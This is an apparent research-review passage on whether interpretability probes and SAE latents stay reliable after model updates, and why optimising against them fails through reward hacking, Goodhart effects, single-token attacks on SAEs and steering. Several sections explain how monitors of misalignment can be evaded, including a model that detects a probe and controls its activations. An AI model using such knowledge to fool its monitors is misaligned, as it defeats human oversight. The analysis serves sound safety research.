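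To see what else had changed, they fitted a truth probe on the original model with 1,600 simple statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. They froze the probe and applied it to statements such as "Marie Curie exists in the real world", using real, fictional and made-up names unrelated to the invented documents. On Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUC for separating real from unreal names fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after grafting and to 0.65 after direct training. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC hardly changed.

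Much of the fall on Qwen probably came from a change in the model rather than a failure of the probe. The same frozen probe still had an AUC of about 0.98 on plain true and false statements of the kind it was trained on. But when asked, the directly trained model gave made-up things an average probability of 60% of being real, up from 6% before. A probe that reads the model's beliefs should reflect this confusion.

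After direct training, the probe's AUC on plain statements that followed chat-style prompts fell from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.90, so the probe itself had drifted somewhat. The probe's readings also showed a different error from the model's answers. In the answers, the figure for real things stayed at about 91% while the figure for made-up things rose. In the probe's readings, real things fell from 76% to 60%, while made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. Both show that the model separates fact from fiction less well, but a developer who used the probe as a target would be correcting a different error from the one users see.

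Developers can also use drift to detect misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as harmful medical tips, can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took seven directions from each model before fine-tuning, for traits such as honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. At each checkpoint they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction. A second model, trained on earlier runs, used these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers.

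On datasets it had not seen, this monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. When it used seven directions for traits like humour and formality instead, it missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 44%. The size of the movement alone was not enough to distinguish dangerous training from harmless training. When Nghiem and colleagues trained matched models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions, the harmless training moved one model 72% as far as the dangerous training did. So the monitor's seven old directions together kept useful information throughout fine-tuning, but Nghiem and colleagues don't claim that each direction separately measures its trait, which an optimisation target would require.

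### Models trained from scratch

How well a probe lasts can depend on its design, even within a single training run. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a half-trained model would answer a question correctly. One design, a small network that reads the activations of every layer, had an AUC of 0.764 at step 200,000 and 0.751 on the final model. Another, which adds small adjustments to the model's weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 because those adjustments no longer suited the changed weights. The result doesn't carry over directly to concept directions, because these probes predict success at a task rather than a concept, and a plain linear probe did poorly even when trained and tested at the same step (0.581 at step 800,000).

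Two models trained from different random weights have no common coordinates. If you rotated every activation in a model and changed the weights that write or read those activations to match, the outputs would stay the same, apart from some details of how networks rescale their activations, but every concept would lie in a different direction. Little in training favours one of these arrangements over another. The models' activations may also differ in length. Those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B have 3,584 numbers and those of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096, so a probe trained on one can't be applied to the other. Tsatsos cites a related result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built models that misbehave when given a trigger. Directions that revealed the trigger worked across models with the same base but not across different bases.

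A linear map can supply the missing translation. Run the same texts through both models, and find the matrix M that minimises the total of

‖M·hᴮ − hᴬ‖²

over all the texts. The old probe can then read M·hᴮ, which is the same as using the direction Mᵀw in model B. Suppose that the probe on model A reads the first component, and that some text has the activation (3, 1). If model B has the same representation turned by a quarter circle, the activation there is (−1, 3). The old probe would give −1 instead of 3. The map turns the probe's direction from (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the reading is 3 again.

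Fitting the map requires only pairs of activations, not labels, but it favours the directions along which activations vary most. If one text in 10,000 involves nerve agents, a map that loses this concept completely has almost the same total error as one that keeps it. The paired texts should therefore include many examples of the concept, and the owner still needs labelled examples to test the result. The map also adds an error, w·(M·hᴮ − hᴬ), to each reading, and an optimiser can raise the reading by raising this error instead of w·hᴬ.

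The alternative is to extract a new direction from the new model using the same examples. Nghiem and colleagues did this with two larger models, then applied the predictor they had trained on the smaller ones. It worked well on Phi-4 but missed every dangerous checkpoint on Qwen2.5-14B. After they refitted the predictor on that model's own training runs, it missed 16% of them. So directions extracted in the same way can produce readings that need to be interpreted differently in each model.

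### Whether a new model must have the same concept

Both methods depend on the new model representing the concept in some form. The most ambitious argument that it will is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. As part of their evidence, they compared language models with vision models. For each captioned picture, they found the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both sets. The overlap was larger for better language models.

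In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the similarity between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours, and the paper leaves open whether that is a lot. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in 2026 that common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, while the agreement about neighbours remained. This matters for linear maps, which need the overall shape to match, because two representations can have the same neighbours even if one is flat and the other curved. Two language models trained on similar text probably have more in common than a language model and a vision model, but the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that any particular safety concept is part of what they share.

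Wentworth, whose plan to retarget an AI's search depends on shared concepts, has looked with David Lorell for conditions under which two minds must share one. They call a variable that meets the conditions a natural latent. (This is a latent in the statistical sense of an unobserved variable, not a component of an SAE.) Take two pieces of evidence about the world, X₁ and X₂, and an unobserved variable Λ. In the simplest exact version, Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

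1. Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
2. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Two agents may make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. The theorem is that if Λᴬ satisfies mediation and Λᴮ satisfies redundancy, then Λᴮ is a function of Λᴬ. The proof is that for any fixed value of Λᴬ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and redundancy means that Λᴮ can be worked out from either of them. A quantity that two independent variables each determine cannot vary, so Λᴮ has a single value for each value of Λᴬ. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, and the two agents have the same concept up to a change of notation. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions do.

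For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 10,000 flips of a bent coin, and let Λ be the coin's chance of landing heads. Given Λ, one batch provides no further information about the other, and either batch is enough to estimate Λ to within about half a percentage point. So Λ is very nearly a natural latent. The result of the 37th flip in the first batch is not a natural latent, because it can't be determined from the second batch. Λ wouldn't be one either if each batch had only ten flips, since the estimate would then be uncertain by about 16 percentage points.

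The theorem is of limited use to the owner of a probe. It guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may not be linear. For example, one agent might store the coin's chance of heads as p and the other as log(p/(1 − p)). Each value determines the other, but a straight line fits the relation badly when p is near 0 or 1. The theorem also concerns variables in a probabilistic model, and does not show whether or where a network stores them in its activations. Finally, it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, which real models do only roughly, and probably least well on rare and dangerous topics.

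Many safety concepts may not meet the conditions. Whether a request is harmful often depends on one detail, such as whether someone is asking how to kill a process or a person, and half of the request may not reveal that detail. If the pieces of evidence are the two halves of a request, harmfulness fails the redundancy condition. A person's general honesty over many conversations is a better candidate, since each conversation gives some evidence of it. The strongest theoretical case for shared concepts therefore applies better to broad, repeated regularities than to the single harmful request that a probe usually has to catch.

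### What to measure again after an update

The angle between the old and new probe directions is easy to compute, but Tsatsos found no clear relation between this angle and the change in accuracy. Testing the probe on labelled examples is a better check. These should include harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones and at least one dataset unlike the training data. A text-only classifier should be run on the same examples for comparison.

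After a model changes, a probe may still rank cases well even though the scale of its scores has shifted, so the error rates at the threshold in use need to be checked separately. Nghiem and colleagues tuned their monitor on models fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights. When they applied it to models with all weights trained, its AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. Liu and colleagues found a cleaner example by adding random noise to a model's weights. The probe's AUC remained at 0.76, but its average prediction fell only from 52% to 46% while the model's actual success rate fell from 50% to 29%.

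If the old probe does worse on the new model, the owner should fit a new one to the new model's activations on the same examples. If the new probe works well, this suggests that the representation has moved, and the new probe can replace the old one. If it also does badly, the model may no longer represent the concept in a form a linear probe can read, or the examples may no longer match what the model represents as true. Refitting doesn't always help. When Nghiem and colleagues started from models that were already misaligned, their monitor failed, and recalibrating it did not make it reliable again.

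A comparison also needs to control for changes unrelated to the update. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the original prompt, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt to the task. Padding of the same length caused a similar loss. A developer who changed the system prompt along with the model might wrongly attribute such a loss to the new weights. So the old and new models should get the same prompts, in the chat format that users will encounter.

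Someone who uses the direction as a target has to test its effect as well as its accuracy, by steering the new model along it and examining the output. Training against the probe updates the model at every step and causes far more drift than any of the ordinary updates above. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, while the frozen probe stopped flagging harmful answers.

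## Why a good detector can be a poor target

An ordinary update to a model is not aimed at any probe, so any damage to the probe is accidental. Optimising a probe's reading, however, favours whatever raises the reading, even where the probe is mistaken. A probe that makes few errors on ordinary text can therefore make large errors on the texts or activations that an optimiser selects.

### Selecting the error along with the concept

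Write the reading as s = c + e, where c is how much of the concept a text has and e is the probe's error. Suppose that the two are independent and normal with mean 0, and that c has variance 1 and e has variance 0.25. The reading then has variance 1.25, or a standard deviation of 1.12. For this case, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula

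expected c for a given s = s × Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(e)) = 0.8s

A text three standard deviations above the mean has a reading of 3.35 and an expected c of 2.7. The reading is higher than the expected c, but a higher reading still indicates more of the concept.

Now let one text in a thousand have a flaw that adds 10 to s and nothing to c, and let the optimiser pick the text with the highest reading out of n. For n = 100:

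1. The chance that none of the 100 texts has the flaw is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.
2. In that case, the highest reading is on average 2.51 standard deviations up, at 2.80, and the expected c is 0.8 × 2.80 = 2.24.
3. Otherwise a flawed text almost certainly wins, and its expected c is close to 0.
4. The overall expected c is about 0.905 × 2.24 ≈ 2.03.

Among 10,000 texts, about ten have the flaw. The winner is the best of those ten, with an expected c of about 1.35.

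| Texts compared | Chance of a flawed winner | Expected reading | Expected c | Expected c without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5 | 2.03 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.9 | 1.22 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 11.7 | 1.35 | 3.44 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 12.8 | 2.24 | 3.92 |

The reading rises throughout, while c falls to a low of about 0.8 at around 3,000 texts and then recovers. It recovers because every flawed text gets the same bonus, so once all the top-scoring texts are flawed, the differences between them reflect the concept again. If the bonus varied, selection would favour the texts with the largest bonus, and c might never recover.

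This flaw would barely change the AUC. AUC is an average over pairs of ordinary examples, so a flaw in one negative example out of a thousand can lower it by at most 0.001, for example from 0.950 to 0.949. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing no flawed text. AUC therefore gives very little information about the extreme readings that an optimiser selects.

Even a small flaw can make a good detector a poor target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common: one has a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but a misleading feature raises its score to 0.64. When the outputs appear at these frequencies, the correlation between score and quality works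 out at about 0.88, but the output with the highest score is the worst of the three.

### How far an activation has to move

An optimiser that can change activations doesn't have to wait for a flawed text to turn up. The shortest move from an activation to a linear probe's boundary, where the reading z is 0, runs along the probe's direction w and has length

|z| / ‖w‖

Every component of the activation perpendicular to w can stay exactly as it was.

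This move can be very short. Suppose activations have 4,096 components, each with a standard deviation of about 1, so that a typical activation has length 64. Suppose also that w has length 1, and that the probe's readings average 2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The probe then has an AUC of 0.998, but a move of length 2, about 3% of the activation's length, takes a typical harmful prompt to the boundary, and a move of length 4 takes it to the harmless average. The other 4,095 dimensions may still contain all the information the model needs to recognise the request as harmful.

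Such a move could also remove the harm, if the later layers rely on w to represent the harm. The geometry only shows how little has to change. Steering can make exactly this move, but training can make it only if some change in the weights produces it, and a search over texts can reach only activations that some text causes. These limits give the probe some protection, but its AUC doesn't measure how much.

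A linear reading also has no upper limit. An optimiser can push it from 2 to 40, even though the probe's training data doesn't show what a reading of 40 means.

### Four kinds of failure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

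Regressional failure is the normal case above, in which selecting for a high reading also selects for noise. It affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to overcome, because we can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much to discount a high reading (here, by a fifth).

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. The measure may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the world may behave differently in the new cases, as wind does above a certain height. In language models, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation leads to outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality then dominate the score.

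Causal failure occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what it measures, as when a teacher changes students' grades instead of teaching them. Steering along a probe's direction w likewise changes the probe's output without affecting the model's use of the concept, unless later layers use that direction for the concept.

Adversarial failure requires a second agent that knowingly exploits the measure for its own goals. A model might do this if it could tell when a probe was monitoring it and could control its own activations. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial failure in their experiments because their models were too weak, and they warned against extrapolating their results to stronger models.

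### True quality rises and then falls

The best measurements of over-optimisation come from reward models, which are language models with an added output that scores text. Developers usually train a reward model on human preferences, then train another model to produce text that it scores highly. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

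They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over texts from the optimised model. Picking the best of n texts gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 texts and 10 for 60,000. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

- best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α measures the early gains and β how quickly the proxy goes wrong. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

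Independent normal errors would slow the rise but never reverse it, so they can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation, while optimising a larger model did not make it noticeably worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

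In recent experiments, the true reward often plateaus instead of falling. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a proxy for legal reasoning that rewarded surface features rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

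*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether equally good detectors make equally good targets. It optimised models against proxy reward models matched for accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score did not reflect a real gain in quality, and the models failed in different ways depending on their proxy, which could not be predicted from the proxies' accuracy. One proxy favoured confident details, and in 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on it invented facts about things that don't exist. The other favoured displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

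### When to stop

If true quality rises to a peak before it falls, a developer could stop optimising there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this peak the hacking threshold and gives an algorithm for finding it from examples with both proxy and true scores. The paper also presents a theorem that true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem seems too general, because c in the table above changes direction twice, and would still do so if one capped its values to meet the theorem's requirement of a bounded reward. The algorithm's main limitation is that it needs true scores for the kind of text that optimisation selects, and ordinary test data rarely contain such text.

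Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that requires a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, but no true scores. They represent each possible way of behaving as a point in a region with flat walls, where the true reward and the proxy each increase steadily in one direction. Under the rule, optimisation stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, where θ is the largest possible angle between the two directions.

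Here is an example in two dimensions:

- The true reward increases along (1, 0) and the proxy along (0.8, 0.6), an angle of 37 degrees.
- Moving along the proxy's direction first gains 0.8 of true reward per step.
- The path then hits a wall that runs along (−0.28, 0.96). Each step along the wall still gains 0.35 of proxy reward but loses 0.28 of true reward.
- Since 0.35 is less than sin 37° = 0.6, the rule says to stop at the wall.

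The rule is cautious because the developer doesn't know the true direction. If the true direction were (0.28, 0.96), which is also 37 degrees from the proxy, each step along the wall would gain 0.84, and stopping would give up that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 small simulations, such as agents moving on grids. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Their rule prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Its guarantee also doesn't hold if θ is too small. Choosing θ for a probe means bounding the probe's error over everything the optimiser could produce, and a test-set score can't provide that bound.

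The amount of labelled data matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In theory and approximately in their data, the best achievable true reward grows in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. So K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Taken at face value, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing texts and didn't train the model that wrote them.

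### When a KL penalty fails

Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to discourage a model from moving far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

The penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. For example, suppose that a text's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, and that a model learns to write texts with errors above t a fraction 1/t of the time. This raises the average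 reward by more than 1 when t is at least 10. The KL divergence is 0.14 for t = 10 but only 0.006 for t = 1,000, so the penalty shrinks as the texts become more extreme. If the errors were normal with variance 1, raising the average by 1 would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 16,000 generated texts looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens also found none useful to an optimiser, since producing the best one just 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 for a gain of under 0.03. These results are only partly reassuring, because Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

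A developer could examine a probe's readings in the same way, and some probes may do worse. If a probe gives weight to the few huge values Delisle and Tan studied, its readings could have much heavier tails than its test-set results suggest.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. In the selection example, suppose the developer caps the reading at 3 and picks at random among the texts that reach the cap. About 0.36% of ordinary texts reach it, along with nearly all the flawed ones, so roughly one pick in five is flawed. The expected c is then about 2.1, even with a million texts. But the cap must apply to each text separately, because if it applies only to the average reward, a few extreme texts can still bring the average up to the cap.

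*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) presents a method that varies how cautiously it selects a response to each prompt. The method estimates the shape of the upper tail of the proxy scores, then chooses between picking the top-scoring response and spreading the choice more widely. It improved results on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, but its estimate of how far the proxy scores can be trusted comes from those same scores.

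### Whether a simple probe leaves less room for error

Most of this evidence concerns reward models, and one could argue that a probe is safer. Training a reward model usually adjusts all the weights of a language model to fit the preference data, including any quirks. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights and can only add up features that the model has already learned from far more text. Aouad and colleagues' theory doesn't rule out this argument, because they assume that the comparisons are the only source of information about which responses are good, while a probe can also use what the model learned earlier.

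But a linear probe is only partly as simple as it looks. A reward model's score is also a linear function of a language model's last activations, and the route from text to the probe's reading can be just as complicated. The difference is that training a reward model adjusts the underlying model, while training a probe leaves it unchanged. That adjustment might add errors, but it might also correct some. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, the opposite of what we would expect if simplicity gave protection. Manheim and Garrabrant also list an overly simple measure as one cause of extremal failure. When training runs through the activations, a linear probe's gradient always points the same way, which makes it easy for the optimiser to follow.

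The argument is most plausible when labels are scarce, and the gold-model design could test it. Researchers would have a gold model label texts for a concept such as honesty, then train a linear probe and a full reward model on those labels, starting from the same language model. They would choose pairs that are equally accurate on new texts and optimise against each, first by picking the best of up to several thousand candidates and then with reinforcement learning. They would then compare how high the gold score rises before it falls. If the argument is right, the gold score should peak higher when the probe is the target. Repeating the test with a few hundred to a few hundred thousand labels would show whether this advantage disappears as the reward model gets more data.

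## Searching for inputs and steering activations

An optimiser can alter a reading without changing the model's weights, either by searching for an input that produces a high reading or by editing the activation directly while the model runs. The model and the probe stay fixed, so any failure was already possible before the optimiser started.

### Images and prompts that excite one feature

Researchers first used input search on image models, where it is called feature visualisation. They start from random noise, calculate how each pixel affects a chosen neuron's activation, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat. They hope the finished image will show what the neuron detects. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for the same task on text, traces the method to work by Mordvintsev and colleagues in 2015 and Olah and colleagues in 2017.

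Without further constraints, the search tends to produce an image that looks like television static, even though the neuron responds to it very strongly. Suppose a cat classifier computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter or darker in cat pictures than in other pictures, and its weight is 1 if it is brighter and −1 if it is darker. A typical cat picture then scores 100 points more than a typical picture of something else. But brightening every pixel with a weight of 1 by 0.02 and darkening the rest by the same amount adds 200 points to any picture, and a person would hardly notice the change. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the added pattern looks like noise.

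Researchers therefore restrict the search to more natural images. They can penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, shift or rotate the image slightly at each step so that only patterns robust to these changes remain, or search only among images that a generative model can produce.

Text is harder to search because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, look for the prompt t that maximises

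f(t) − λ × (average surprise of the tokens in t)

where f is the reading, and a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. With λ = 0 the search returns gibberish, because fluent text is a tiny fraction of all possible strings of tokens. No single λ suits every feature, so their algorithm develops several prompts side by side, each judged with a different λ. The user gets a range of prompts, from fluent ones with moderate readings to nonsense with extreme ones.

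In one test, the algorithm searched for 12-token prompts that did not contain the word "dog" but made Pythia-12B predict it next. The score measured how far "dog" led the next most likely token. A fairly fluent prompt about animals that can "quickly startle your" scored 0.97, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise) of 91, compared with about 40 for typical training text of that length. A stranger prompt containing "canine" scored 3.24 at a perplexity of 208. The highest score, 4.62, came from a jumble of word fragments and code with a perplexity of 18,840, about 90 times that of the "canine" prompt.

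Thompson and colleagues also studied a neuron that responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Their search showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combining phrases, as in "i.e. for example", raises its activation further. People rarely write such combinations, so a search through real text would probably miss them. Many unrelated prompts also activate the neuron up to a value of about 5, but nearly all the prompts that exceed this value are about examples. A high value is therefore better evidence of the concept than a moderate one, but an optimiser still gets the highest values by piling up these phrases rather than by giving better examples.

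*ADAPT* (2026) suggests that a fluency constraint might keep the search from getting stuck at a low activation, and might also exclude prompts that activate the feature strongly but have nothing to do with its usual pattern. Excluding those prompts is helpful for understanding the feature, but it can mislead someone who wants to use the feature as a target. The resulting prompts look natural because of the constraint, so their naturalness is no evidence that the feature would remain a stable target for an optimiser without one.

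### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of constraining the search. During training, an algorithm makes the small change to each image that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier is trained to label the altered image correctly. When someone later optimises an image against this classifier, the changes tend to be recognisable to people. For example, an image optimised towards "cat" starts to show cat-like features instead of static.

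The cat example shows why. If an adversary can shift each pixel by up to ε, it can use a weight wᵢ to move the reading away from the correct class by up to ε|wᵢ|. If the pixel's average brightness in each class is m from the midpoint between the two averages, the weight moves the reading toward the correct class by only m|wᵢ| on average. Here m is 0.005, half the gap of 0.01, so with ε = 0.02 the adversary can more than cancel the weight's benefit, and training favours dropping the weight. The remaining patterns differ between cats and other things by more than the adversary can change them. Raising the reading then requires changing those patterns, which are usually large enough to see.

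A linear probe could also be trained adversarially. If an adversary can move each activation by up to ε, the worst move lowers a positive example's reading by ε‖w‖. This acts much like the penalty on large weights discussed earlier, so a large ε turns the probe towards the difference of means. But the protection would be weaker than for image classifiers, for two reasons. First, adversarial training changes every layer of a classifier, while training a probe leaves the model unchanged, so any odd texts that produce misleading activations would still do so. Second, small changes to pixels almost never change what an image shows, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, so anyone who trains a probe on altered texts has to check that each alteration preserves the concept.

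### One changed token and an SAE

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how little of a text an optimiser needs to change to alter the SAE's description of it. They took short texts of about 5 to 30 tokens and let a search algorithm replace or append a single token. The search aimed either to make the SAE's description as different as possible from the original one, or to make it resemble the description of an unrelated text. For example, the original text could be a harmful request and the unrelated text a harmless one.

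Li and colleagues measured success in two ways. For the description as a whole, they calculated what share of the most active latents two texts had in common. For single latents, they counted how often the search switched a chosen latent on or off. They tested SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B.

One token was usually enough to change which latents were most active, and changed texts shared only about 20% to 30% of their most active latents with the original. When the search tried to match an unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. The search could manipulate over 60% of the selected latents, and it succeeded in about 90% of attempts to switch latents off. It also switched off latents with clear, consistent labels. It consistently failed only at switching on the latents that were least active on a text, many of which are probably dead (no input activates them). These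 figures are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker free to choose the best position would do better.

Linear probes for broad concepts, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive, had a miss rate at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the changed texts than on the originals. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks hardly alter the model's internal representations. This evidence is a little indirect, since a probe measures only one direction and the rest of the activation may have moved a good deal. The comparison also favours the probes, because the search targeted only the SAE. The earlier calculation of how small a change can move an activation across a probe's boundary suggests that probes would do worse if they were the target.

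Some of the instability occurs without any attack. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the changed text shared only 66% to 73% of its most active latents with the original, although none of the individual latents selected for testing switched on or off. A latent can therefore be stable under ordinary rewording and still be easy to switch off on purpose, so a developer who wants to use one as a target needs to test it against both rewording and deliberate attacks.

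### Adding a direction, and adding too much of it

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v has length 1 and α sets the strength, so it needs no search. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 with a latent for hair while the model continued the words "She saw". At low strength the continuation didn't change. At a suitable strength the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. At high strength it repeated "hair hair hair" over and over.

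Simple geometry explains some of this. Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next calculation. If h has length 64 and v is at right angles to it, rescaling h + αv back to that length multiplies everything that was in h by

64 / √(64² + α²)

Steering with strength α multiplies the rest of the activation by 0.995 for α = 6.4, 0.71 for α = 64 and 0.32 for α = 192. Strong steering therefore adds one concept but also shrinks the model's representation of everything else, including the question it was supposed to answer.

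*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model gave every steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, steering beyond a certain strength also reduced how much of the concept appeared in the answer.

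The same study tested how well each method detected the concepts. The table gives averages over four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

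The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Choosing an SAE latent for its accuracy on labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Asking the model to include the concept worked better than every kind of steering. That comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but it matters to anyone choosing a method.

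### Choosing latents by what they do

Later studies found that Wu and colleagues had underrated SAEs. Arad and colleagues distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that clearly affect the output. To find the second kind, they turn a latent up while the model reads a neutral phrase and check whether this promotes the words that the latent's decoder direction points to. Latents that detect clear input patterns were common in early layers, latents with clear output effects were common in late layers, and few latents had both properties. For example, one latent in layer 8 was strongly active on the word "primary", but steering with it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school".

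When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with a clear effect on the output, SAE steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 on AxBench at two layers of the larger model, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement, because the unfiltered latents already scored 0.293 and 0.387. Filtering also removes concepts from the test. Even a low threshold excluded about 60% of latents in their experiments, and the higher average doesn't help a developer whose concept is among those excluded.

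In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate strength for each latent. On several forums, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but worse than prompting. They also screened latents for their effect on the output, but dropping this step made only a modest difference. So for topics like these, latents chosen by what activates them often steer well. This may be because the words that show a text is about baseball are much the same as those a model uses to write about it. There is less reason to expect this overlap for honesty or harmfulness. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and think it more useful for testing labels than for production.

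*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Latents with directions close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including the several latents that an SAE has split a concept into.

### A family of directions between probe and difference of means

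A stronger push can look like a better direction, and most comparisons of steering methods don't separate the two. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by comparing directions at the same side effect. They use a family of directions that runs from the covariance-adjusted discriminant to the difference of means:

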